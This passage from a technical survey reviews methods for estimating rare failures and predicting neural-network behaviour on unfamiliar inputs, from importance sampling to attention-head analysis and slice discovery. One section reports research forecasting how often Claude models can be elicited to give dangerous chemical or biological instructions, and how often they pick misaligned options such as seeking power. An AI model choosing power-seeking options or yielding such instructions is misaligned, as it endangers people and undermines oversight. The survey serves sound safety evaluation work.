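Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the rare output more common. Each input x that produces the output then counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is its original probability. Suppose a model gives the rare output only when two particular words both appear, each independently with probability 1/1,000, so the output's true probability is one in a million. If the tester makes each word appear half the time, a quarter of the inputs produce the output, and each counts as 0.000001/0.25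 = 0.000004. The average is still one in a million, and 100 inputs estimate it with a standard error of about 17%.

Importance sampling returns zero if the search never finds an input that produces the output, so Wu and Hilton also tried methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values or scores. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the values just before the final step into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. From 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and then some of the combinations are unrealistic.

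Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat a simpler fit based on the normal distribution. That fit was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. So modelling the internal values was less useful here than searching for suitable inputs, although the search also used the model's gradients.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ask how much that ranking depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton gave an estimate q of a true probability p a penalty of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using some of the true probabilities, which a developer facing an unknown risk wouldn't have.

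Parulekar and Liu used a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced GA-AMLS, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with random internal values, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them and repeats.

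When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD tended to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A developer who wants to avoid missing a dangerous failure could therefore reasonably prefer a less accurate method that tends to overestimate.

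The reference probabilities are also uncertain. For a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce about four successes, so the relative standard error is 48%. Parulekar and Liu also warn that GA-AMLS may find internal values that no text produces, and that its results are estimates under a fitted distribution rather than certified limits.

### Using a rate from one distribution for another

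Like a test score, an estimated failure rate applies only to one distribution of inputs. To cover other conditions, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in use. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as under the wide distribution, then

failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate under the wide distribution.

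If the estimated rate is right, a rate of one in a billion with k = 1,000 would guarantee at most one failure in a million uses, even if conditions in use differed from those in every test set. For road signs, k might be manageable if a formula describes the possible conditions well. For a language model, k would be enormous if the formula treated text as a random sequence of independent words, because such sequences almost never form real sentences. The method would need a much better description of possible texts and accurate estimates of far smaller probabilities.

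### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a sample

Jones and colleagues do without a formula for the inputs or a theory of the network. They use the fact that a language model's answers vary when someone repeats a query. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance p the query's elicitation probability and convert it to a score

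ψ = −log(−log p).

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, the largest values in many kinds of data follow a simple pattern. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above t is roughly a straight line, a·t + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

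Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.6. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 0.7%. The threshold rises by 0.4 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast for one query in 100,000 is a score above −0.8. That corresponds to a probability of 11%, far higher than for any query in the test.

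The method was tested on Anthropic's 2024 Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, the method forecast the highest elicitation probability (the probability that a request produces the harmful behavior) among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most of the tests, this was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate.

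The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

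Forecasts were better in two other experiments. In a smaller one that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In the other, 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet jobs and personalities. The researchers forecast the highest probability that the model would choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

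These experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the test queries from the same source as the later queries, so they did not examine a shift between the two. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning agents to make such forecasts more reliable. The training can account for a difference between test and deployment that developers anticipate, but the experiment with this feature did not test unanticipated differences.

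### Evidence that could settle particular cases

The methods have very different support on trained models:

| Method | Networks tested | Inputs | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | untrained, up to width 256 | random numbers with a known formula | the cumulants left out have little effect |
| Importance sampling | trained transformers with one to four layers | random tokens with a known distribution | the search finds the inputs that matter |
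| QLD and GA-AMLS | the same transformers | the same | the modelled internal values are realistic even in rare cases |
| Extrapolation from the worst queries | Claude models of 2024 | queries written by another model | the straight line continues and later queries have the same source |

The last method uses no interpretable structure, but it is the only one with results on models that companies sold to the public. It is therefore the most practical of the four for a current language model, provided the developer can collect representative queries. The cumulant propagation results are stronger evidence that calculation can beat sampling in principle than that it will do so for a trained model.

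Wu and colleagues go further and conjecture that a method based on a network's mechanisms can match any other estimation method, given information about how training produced the weights. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The researchers call the conjecture bold, and random networks are too special a case to provide much evidence about it.

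ARC has proposed a standard that both sides could use to judge estimators. An estimator should be at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time, averaged over many randomly chosen questions about the network. If it were tested on a single question known in advance, the explanation it uses could just contain the answer. Supporters of proofs could accept good results on these random questions as evidence that the estimator works for failures common enough to check.

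Accuracy on failures as rare as one in a million would be weaker evidence about much rarer failures. An estimator might still miss a failure that depends on an unusual connection between many neurons. A stricter test would use trained models small enough to run on every input, such as those that find the largest of four numbers. Some of these models would contain a rare failure planted by researchers. Wu and colleagues name adversarially chosen networks as a key challenge, so the cumulant method has not yet passed such a test.

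Supporters of estimates object that nobody has proved a useful bound for a whole language model over a set of inputs that includes the conditions that matter. They would have no reason to reject such a proof. A useful accuracy bound for a trained transformer with many layers would weaken their objection considerably.

Developers can also combine a proof with an estimate. Suppose a proof shows that a model is correct on 95% of the cases it meets. If the developer tests 3,000 random cases from the other 5% and finds no errors, the error rate in that 5% is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The overall rate is then below 0.005%. Without the proof, establishing the same limit would take about 60,000 error-free tests.

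## Whether structure found on familiar inputs predicts behaviour on unfamiliar ones

Most explanations of larger networks have not been proven to hold on untested inputs. Researchers find structure by running the network on the inputs they have, then assume that it holds for others. For example, if a traffic-sign classifier subtracts a fixed penalty for fog in every test image, they assume that it subtracts the same penalty when severe darkness and blur are also present. If this assumption is false, a check of missing conditions that relies on the structure may be wrong.

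Researchers can test it by predicting a network's behaviour on new inputs from its internals on old ones, and then running the new inputs.

### Two rules that agree on the training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with 270 small transformers. Each model read a string of up to 40 brackets and answered true or false. Two rules fitted the training labels equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are

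counting: o(n) = c(n);

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

Every training string satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `((()`. The string `())(` is different:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing brackets so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The difference ends at 0, so the string is true under the counting rule. But the difference falls to −1 at the third position, where a closing bracket has nothing to match, so the string is false under the nesting rule. The out-of-distribution test consisted of 1,000 such strings.

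The models differed in their number of layers (one, two or three), number of attention heads, starting weights, order of training examples and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings from the same source as the training data. On the test strings, 66 models always followed the counting rule, while 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, as the nesting rule requires. Only three of those 28 rejected every string. As with the 100 copies of BERT, accuracy on the fresh strings did not reveal these differences.

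### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues then looked inside the models for signs of the nesting rule, using only familiar strings. They recorded the attention weights at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer. Each attention head computes its own weights.

A position counted as a violation if the running difference there was below zero. A head tracked violations in a string if some threshold separated the weights of the violations from those of all other positions. A head counted as hierarchical if it did this in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

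Nearly all hierarchical heads were either violation-detecting or sign-matching. The sequence `())(((` breaks both rules, so it could occur in the training data. Its running difference is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, so only the third position is a violation. A violation-detecting head gives that position the highest weight. A sign-matching head gives more weight to violations only when the last symbol is a violation. The last symbol of this sequence is not, so the head gives more weight to the other five positions. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

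These heads were a good sign that a model followed the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer models that had one, 96% rejected more than half of the badly nested strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had none.

In a stricter test, the researchers compared the head rule with two alternatives on models that had not been used to set up the prediction. One alternative was a random forest given general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position of the weights. The other used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. The table gives the AUC for identifying the models in the nesting group.

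| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings were available, the settings alone were the best predictor of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. For new settings, they were almost useless, while the models' internals still helped. This is good evidence that a model's internals on familiar inputs carry information about its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. It is weaker evidence that readable structure in particular does, since the general statistics, which make no reference to nesting, did slightly better than the heads.

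Some models followed neither intended rule. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 labelled a test string true if and only if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. A researcher who compared the models' internals with the two intended rules could have missed the shortcut.

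### Components that change their role

The explanation of a single component was less reliable than the overall prediction. Badly nested test strings always end with a running difference of zero, so a sign-matching head should favour non-violating positions. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the test strings, so an accurate description of such a head on the training data would have been wrong about its behaviour on the test strings.

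Li and colleagues also tested what the heads contribute by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly and measuring how often the models then rejected badly nested strings. Models with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer after this ablation, which suggests that the heads had supported the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had worked against the rule within these models, even though they are associated with it across the population.

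This result comes from sorting the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When the researchers sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to reduce rejections for both types. So the heads a developer could identify in advance did not, as a group, work against the rule, and the developer would have needed the unfamiliar strings to find the ones that did.

The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24, perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much. The small effects are still a problem for developers, because a component that looks unimportant in tests on familiar data may determine the answer on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss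 on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

### Forming English questions

A second experiment used 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that differed essentially only in their random seeds. The models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences, these were always the same word.

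Moving the first auxiliary and moving the main auxiliary produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and the second gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into two groups on sentences like this one.

Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for heads that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59, 76% generally moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, and those models made up 85% of all the models that did so. These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models generally moved the main auxiliary, so predicting this for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Predicting it only for models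 with such a head would have been right about 72% of the time, which is a modest improvement.

Ablating these heads changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. So the heads neither clearly supported nor opposed the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues accept this and propose prediction as a goal separate from faithfulness. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to painkiller response without claiming that the hair causes the response.

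A link found across a population of models can help predict how a new one will behave, but someone has to study enough models first. Li and colleagues had hundreds of small models and knew how each behaved on the unfamiliar inputs. A company with one large model has neither a population to study nor those results, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be hard to extend to such cases.

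### Predicting which answers are wrong

A developer with a single language model can ask the narrower question of whether the model's answer to a given unfamiliar input is likely to be right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They hypothesised that internal features that cause the model's right answers on familiar inputs predict errors on unfamiliar ones better than features that merely accompany right answers.

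Huang and colleagues used five tasks. In PriceTag, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two bounds. In IOI, it completes a sentence with the right one of two names. The other three tasks were recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). For each task, the researchers made two changes that left the problem the same but lowered the model's accuracy. For example, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign in PriceTag, and relabelled the options in MMLU from A, B, C and D to Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta.

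The main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research had found in the model. For PriceTag, the algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true. A search on familiar inputs finds the internal values that hold the result of each check. The method then uses interchange interventions to test whether these values still work when they come from an unfamiliar input.

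Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether a price of 7 lira is between 5 and 9 lira. If it used the algorithm, both checks came out true. The researcher copies the value for the lower-bound check into a familiar run in which the item costs $3 and the range is $5 to $9. The model originally answered no because 3 is below 5. With the copied value it should answer yes, since 3 is below 9. After repeating this with several familiar questions, the researcher uses the share of successful swaps as a score for the lira answer. A low score suggests that the model reached the answer in some other way, and that the answer is more likely to be wrong. The researcher can calculate the score without knowing the right answer to the lira question.

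Huang and colleagues compared it with confidence scores, which use the probabilities the model gives to its own words, and with probes trained to recognise right answers from the model's internal values at the last word of the prompt. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones on seven of the ten changes. The confidence result in each row is the best of four versions, which favours confidence scores in the comparison.

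| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, another language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
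| MMLU, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was largest on PriceTag and IOI, where researchers know the algorithm well. For MMLU they know little more than how the model picks an option from a list, because the questions range from abstract algebra to international law.

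The probe shows how easily a feature can fail outside the data where researchers found it. Its AUC was 0.955 on familiar PriceTag questions but fell to 0.627 when the questions used a new currency. On reworded IOI sentences it scored 0.444, slightly worse than guessing.

Counterfactual simulation differs from the probe in method as well as in features, so a fairer test of the hypothesis uses the same kind of probe on two sets of internal values, one with the algorithm's variables and the other with everything else at that point in the model. Averaged over the ten changes, the AUC was 0.78 for the algorithm's variables and 0.68 for the rest. The algorithm's variables did clearly better on seven changes, about equally well on two and worse on one, the reworded IOI sentences. This supports the hypothesis as a tendency with exceptions.

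An AUC of 0.856 also leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. With the new currency, 9% of the answers were wrong. Suppose a cut-off flags three quarters of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones. It would flag about 7 wrong answers and 18 right ones out of every 100, so nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false. Such a cut-off may be acceptable for choosing which answers a person should check, but not for certifying the rest.

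The two groups' results differ on whether causal experiments identify the most useful structure, but they are compatible. Li and colleagues compared many models and found that a component could indicate which rule a model followed without helping to carry it out. Huang and colleagues compared inputs to one model and found that the parts that carried out its algorithm usually predicted its errors best. However, some values in early layers passed nearly every causal interchange test and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

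With counterfactual simulation, a developer also doesn't have to assume that an algorithm found on familiar inputs applies to every new one, because the method checks for signs of the algorithm each time. But it only works on inputs that someone can run, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for establishing in advance that the model is robust under a given condition.

### Several explanations for one network

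Another difficulty is that more than one explanation may fit a model's behaviour even on familiar inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A and not B, or B and not A". These two give the same output for every input but have different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which of them a network uses.

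The network had two hidden layers with three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and together they had 159 perfect matches.

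Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues could not search a large network completely, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Although they accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why.

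Having several competing explanations is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how a network works. It matters for conditions missing from the test data only if the explanations lead to different predictions. All the explanations of the XOR network give the same answers for its four basic inputs, so a user who needs only those answers can choose any of them. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and don't reject it.

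The choice does matter in the bracket task, because the counting and nesting rules agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for a single neuron. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for "doctor", and uses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that controls the gender. If every doctor in their data is male and every man is a doctor, they can't tell whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". Only "doctor" would suggest a bias about professions. More sentences of the same kind would never settle the question, but a few about female doctors or male nurses could.

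When several explanations fit a model's behaviour on familiar inputs, the most useful new tests are inputs for which those explanations imply different behaviour. A handful of these may rule out many explanations. But the developer has to think of the explanations first, and Li and colleagues did not plan for models that used only the first symbol.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers studying large language models often start by using software to find features automatically. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal values from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this tool to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

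Let x be the list of internal values at one layer for one token. The autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,

where b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i(x) is its strength, which is zero or positive. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises the use of many features. With a larger λ, fewer features are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

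The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variation in the model's internal values, so their reconstructions may have missed up to 35%. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were not active on any of 10 million sampled tokens.

The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder, and the formula suggests why. Suppose a feature for some unusual condition would reduce the rebuilding error by 10 units whenever the condition comes up. If it comes up once in 10 million tokens, the feature lowers the average error by only a millionth of a unit, so training puts almost no pressure on the autoencoder to learn it. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how common a concept is and how large the autoencoder must be to have a feature for it. The average therefore hides rare conditions here much as it does in a test score.

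Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which researchers used chat text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web pages. They also warn that if profession and gender are correlated in the data, an autoencoder may find one feature for both. A developer could suppress that feature to remove a bias, then find that it has another role in texts where profession and gender are not correlated.

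### Explanations that carry over

Some features still work on inputs very different from the data on which researchers found them. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active when the model received pictures of the bridge. Three other features they examined closely, for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, also responded to relevant images. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, which a feature that recognised only particular words would not do.

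Images were a new kind of input for the autoencoder but not for Claude 3 Sonnet, which can process both images and text. The result therefore shows that a description of the model can extend to a kind of input absent from the data used to build the description, but it does not test conditions new to the model itself. Templeton and colleagues also chose the four features for their clear meanings, and they say they lack rigorous methods for judging whether features faithfully capture the model's computations.

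It may also be possible to design an explanation from the start to handle change. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) does this for causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how they affect each other. The aim is to replace a detailed model with a simpler one, using a table of weights T that turns the detailed variables into the simple ones. The abstraction error measures how much the two models differ in their responses to corresponding changes.

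Ordinary methods choose T to make this error small for the data at hand. Felekis and colleagues instead solve

minimise over T the largest value, over all ρ within distance ε of the data, of the average abstraction error,

where ρ is a possible distribution of the outside influences on both models. A larger ε covers bigger shifts. The researchers also prove a limit on the worst case. For a single intervention it takes the form

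worst squared error ≤ (e + r_s + r_d ‖T‖)²,

where e is the error on the original data, r_s and r_d are the largest permitted shifts in the simple and detailed models, and ‖T‖ is the most by which T can magnify a change. If e = 2, r_s = 0, r_d = 1 and ‖T‖ = 3, the squared error is 4 on the original data and can't exceed 25 after any permitted shift. An abstraction that relies on large weights has a weaker guarantee, even if it fits the original data equally well.

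In tests with linear causal models, the robust method was slightly worse than the ordinary one when there was little or no shift, and better as the shift grew. On battery manufacturing data with strong added noise, its average error was 297, compared with 320 for the same method without protection against shifts. This difference is small relative to the standard deviations of around 150. On coloured images of handwritten digits, its error was 215, compared with about 22,200 without the protection and 471 for the best competing method.

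The error on the digits depended heavily on the size of ε. The value suggested by the theory gave the error of 215, while the best value gave 48. But the researchers chose the best value using test performance, which a developer without data from the new conditions can't do. The method also requires the user to know which variables affect which, and which changes in one model correspond to which changes in the other. Felekis and colleagues did not apply it to language models. Their work is evidence that abstractions can be made more stable under limited shifts, but nobody has yet shown this for an algorithm recovered from a large network.

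### Standards for an explanation

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should accept an explanation as part of a model's evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their position paper gives reasons for these standards but does not test them experimentally.

An explanation is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong. For example, "without this head, the model will accept more badly nested strings" is easier to refute than "this head helps the model understand structure." Lee and colleagues think that many features from sparse autoencoders don't provide falsifiable explanations, because changing one often affects several behaviours, has inconsistent effects on similar inputs, or has the same effect as changing a different feature.

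An explanation is reproducible only if it reappears when researchers repeat the analysis and still holds after small changes to the inputs. The sign-matching heads that switched sides on unfamiliar strings would not meet a strict version of this standard, although their presence still helped to predict a model's rule. Because of underspecification, a copy retrained with another random seed may use a different rule, so researchers need to check the old copy's explanation again.

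An explanation is predictive if researchers can use it to anticipate failures. Lee and colleagues suggest analysing a model on ordinary inputs to work out which other inputs might make it fail, then building tests from those.

For the traffic-sign classifier, a developer could write down the scores that the nine checks predict for the other 72 combinations, produce 20 of those combinations at random and compare the classifier's scores with the predictions. The chance of finding at least one error is 91% if the explanation is wrong for seven of the 72 combinations, but only 28% if it is wrong for one.

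## Whether a model's internals can reveal conditions nobody listed

The 72 combinations in that check all come from four conditions that somebody listed. Covering arrays and proofs also start from such a list. Some researchers hope to find missing conditions by examining a model's internals, because a network may have learned to respond to conditions nobody thought to list.

### Who writes the list now

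Domain experts write much of the list of conditions to test. A radiologist can name the subtypes of a fracture, and the language researchers behind CheckList could name negation and typing errors. Makers of automated vehicles describe an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which they intend the vehicle to drive itself. Other entries come from records of past failures, such as the earlier bugs that Microsoft's sentiment team had collected.

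All of these sources leave gaps. Experts list differences that matter to people, but a model's output may depend on something people ignore, such as surgical ink on a skin image. A description of the operating domain can include "daylight" and "motorway" without anyone having thought of a white truck against a bright sky. Failure records contain only the failures that somebody noticed.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers commonly look for properties missing from their records by inspecting cases themselves, using software that highlights the parts of an input that contributed to a prediction. This is slow and prone to confirmation bias, since someone who suspects that chest drains influence the predictions will tend to find evidence that they do.

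### Mapping the features a network has learned

In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) propose mapping which internal features a dataset activates and which combinations of them never occur. The map is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows that show which variables depend on which others and tables that give the probabilities.

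To build it, the developer runs the training data through the neural network and records the neurons' values in several layers. A standard statistical method, such as principal component analysis, summarises each layer with a few features, each a weighted sum of the neurons' values. The developer divides each feature's range into intervals and counts how often the inputs fall into each interval for each combination of intervals in the previous layer.

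Suppose the traffic-sign classifier has a feature A in one layer that rises with fog, and a feature B in the next layer that rises with darkness. The developer splits each feature's values at 5 and runs 1,000 training images through the classifier.

| | B below 5 | B at 5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| A below 5 | 720 images | 180 images |
| A at 5 or above | 100 images | 0 images |

The map gives an image with high values of both features the probability

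Pr(A high) × Pr(B high | A high) = 0.1 × 0 = 0.

Berthier and colleagues treat any input with probability zero as an outlier, so the map would flag the first image of a sign in dark fog even if nobody had listed that combination. It never flags a training image, because every combination in the training data has a probability above zero.

The same table gives two measures of how well a dataset covers the features. Feature coverage is the share of each feature's intervals that occur with at least some small probability, averaged over the features. It is 100% here, because both intervals of A and both of B occur. Feature-dependence coverage is the same calculation applied to combinations of each interval with those in the layer before. It is 75%, because one of the four combinations is missing.

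The gap in this example is unlikely to be due to chance. A fifth of the images with low A have high B, and if the same were true of the 100 images with high A, the probability that none of them had high B would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. Either nobody photographed signs in dark fog, or the network can't give both features high values at once. The table doesn't show which. It also doesn't name the features, so the developer has to look at images with high values and work out that they show fog and darkness.

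Empty entries become harder to interpret as the number of features grows. Five features with six intervals each have 7,776 combinations, and the table for one six-interval feature in the next layer has 46,656 entries. Even 60,000 training images would leave many of those entries empty because the dataset is too small.

The map can also miss a new condition. If the classifier never learned to respond to snow on a sign, a snowy sign may produce ordinary values of A and B. Features in the same layer have no arrows between them, so an unusual pair of values there can be detected only through the table for the next layer.

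### Generating inputs for the empty regions

Berthier and colleagues also use the map to generate tests. Their software picks an interval or combination that the existing tests rarely reach and finds a test whose feature value is already close to it. It then solves linear equations and inequalities for the smallest pixel change that should move the feature into the target interval. The software keeps the new image if it is close enough to the original for the old label to remain plausible.

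They tried this on two small networks that read handwritten digits. Each run made up to 100 attempts, and 10% to 60% of them produced a new test. Coverage tended to rise in steps and then stay level for long periods, partly because the new images often missed the interval they were supposed to reach.

Some of the new images were adversarial examples, which the network misclassified although they differed little from digits it had classified correctly. Most of these came from runs whose targets included feature values outside the range of the training data. This suggests that unused regions are a good place to look for errors, although the experiments did not include an equally long random search for comparison.

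The generated images are still slightly altered copies of existing ones. To raise the darkness feature in a foggy photograph, the software might darken scattered pixels, which would not produce a realistic picture of fog at night. A person would have to recognise the missing condition and collect real examples.

The researchers also suggest using the map after deployment, either by flagging outliers or by rebuilding the tables from recent inputs and comparing them with the originals. They tested neither, so their experiments don't show that the map can recognise an unlisted condition in practice.

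### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery methods start from a model's mistakes and search for slices, which are groups of cases that share a property people can name and on which the model does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple form of this on X-rays, with mixed results.

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, describes each image by a list of numbers z from CLIP or a similar model trained on images and text. It then fits a chosen number of slices to the data by maximising the likelihood of all the cases. Each slice contributes

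Pr(slice) × Pr(z | slice) × Pr(y | slice)^γ × Pr(ŷ | slice)^γ

to the likelihood of a case, where y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's answer. A larger γ gives the labels and answers more weight relative to the image's appearance. Domino therefore groups images that look alike and on which the model makes the same kind of mistake. To name a slice, it compares the average of the slice's images with thousands of phrases and returns the closest.

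Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting they had deliberately caused a failure by making a subgroup rare, creating a misleading correlation, or giving a subgroup many wrong labels. Domino found the subgroup where the model failed in 36% of the settings, while no earlier method found it in more than 23%. On the photographs, its top-ranked phrase for the subgroup was the right name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

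Domino normally uses CLIP's description of the images rather than the internals of the model under test. When the researchers used the final-layer values of the trained classifiers instead, average precision on photographs fell by nearly 15 percentage points. This is evidence that a model's own internals are not the best place to look for its blind spots.

The difference was much smaller for misleading correlations. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them, but one trained on few examples of a condition may not distinguish it internally from similar cases. Internals therefore seem more useful for finding cues that a model relies on than for finding conditions that were rare in its training data.

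### Error groups described in a model's own concepts

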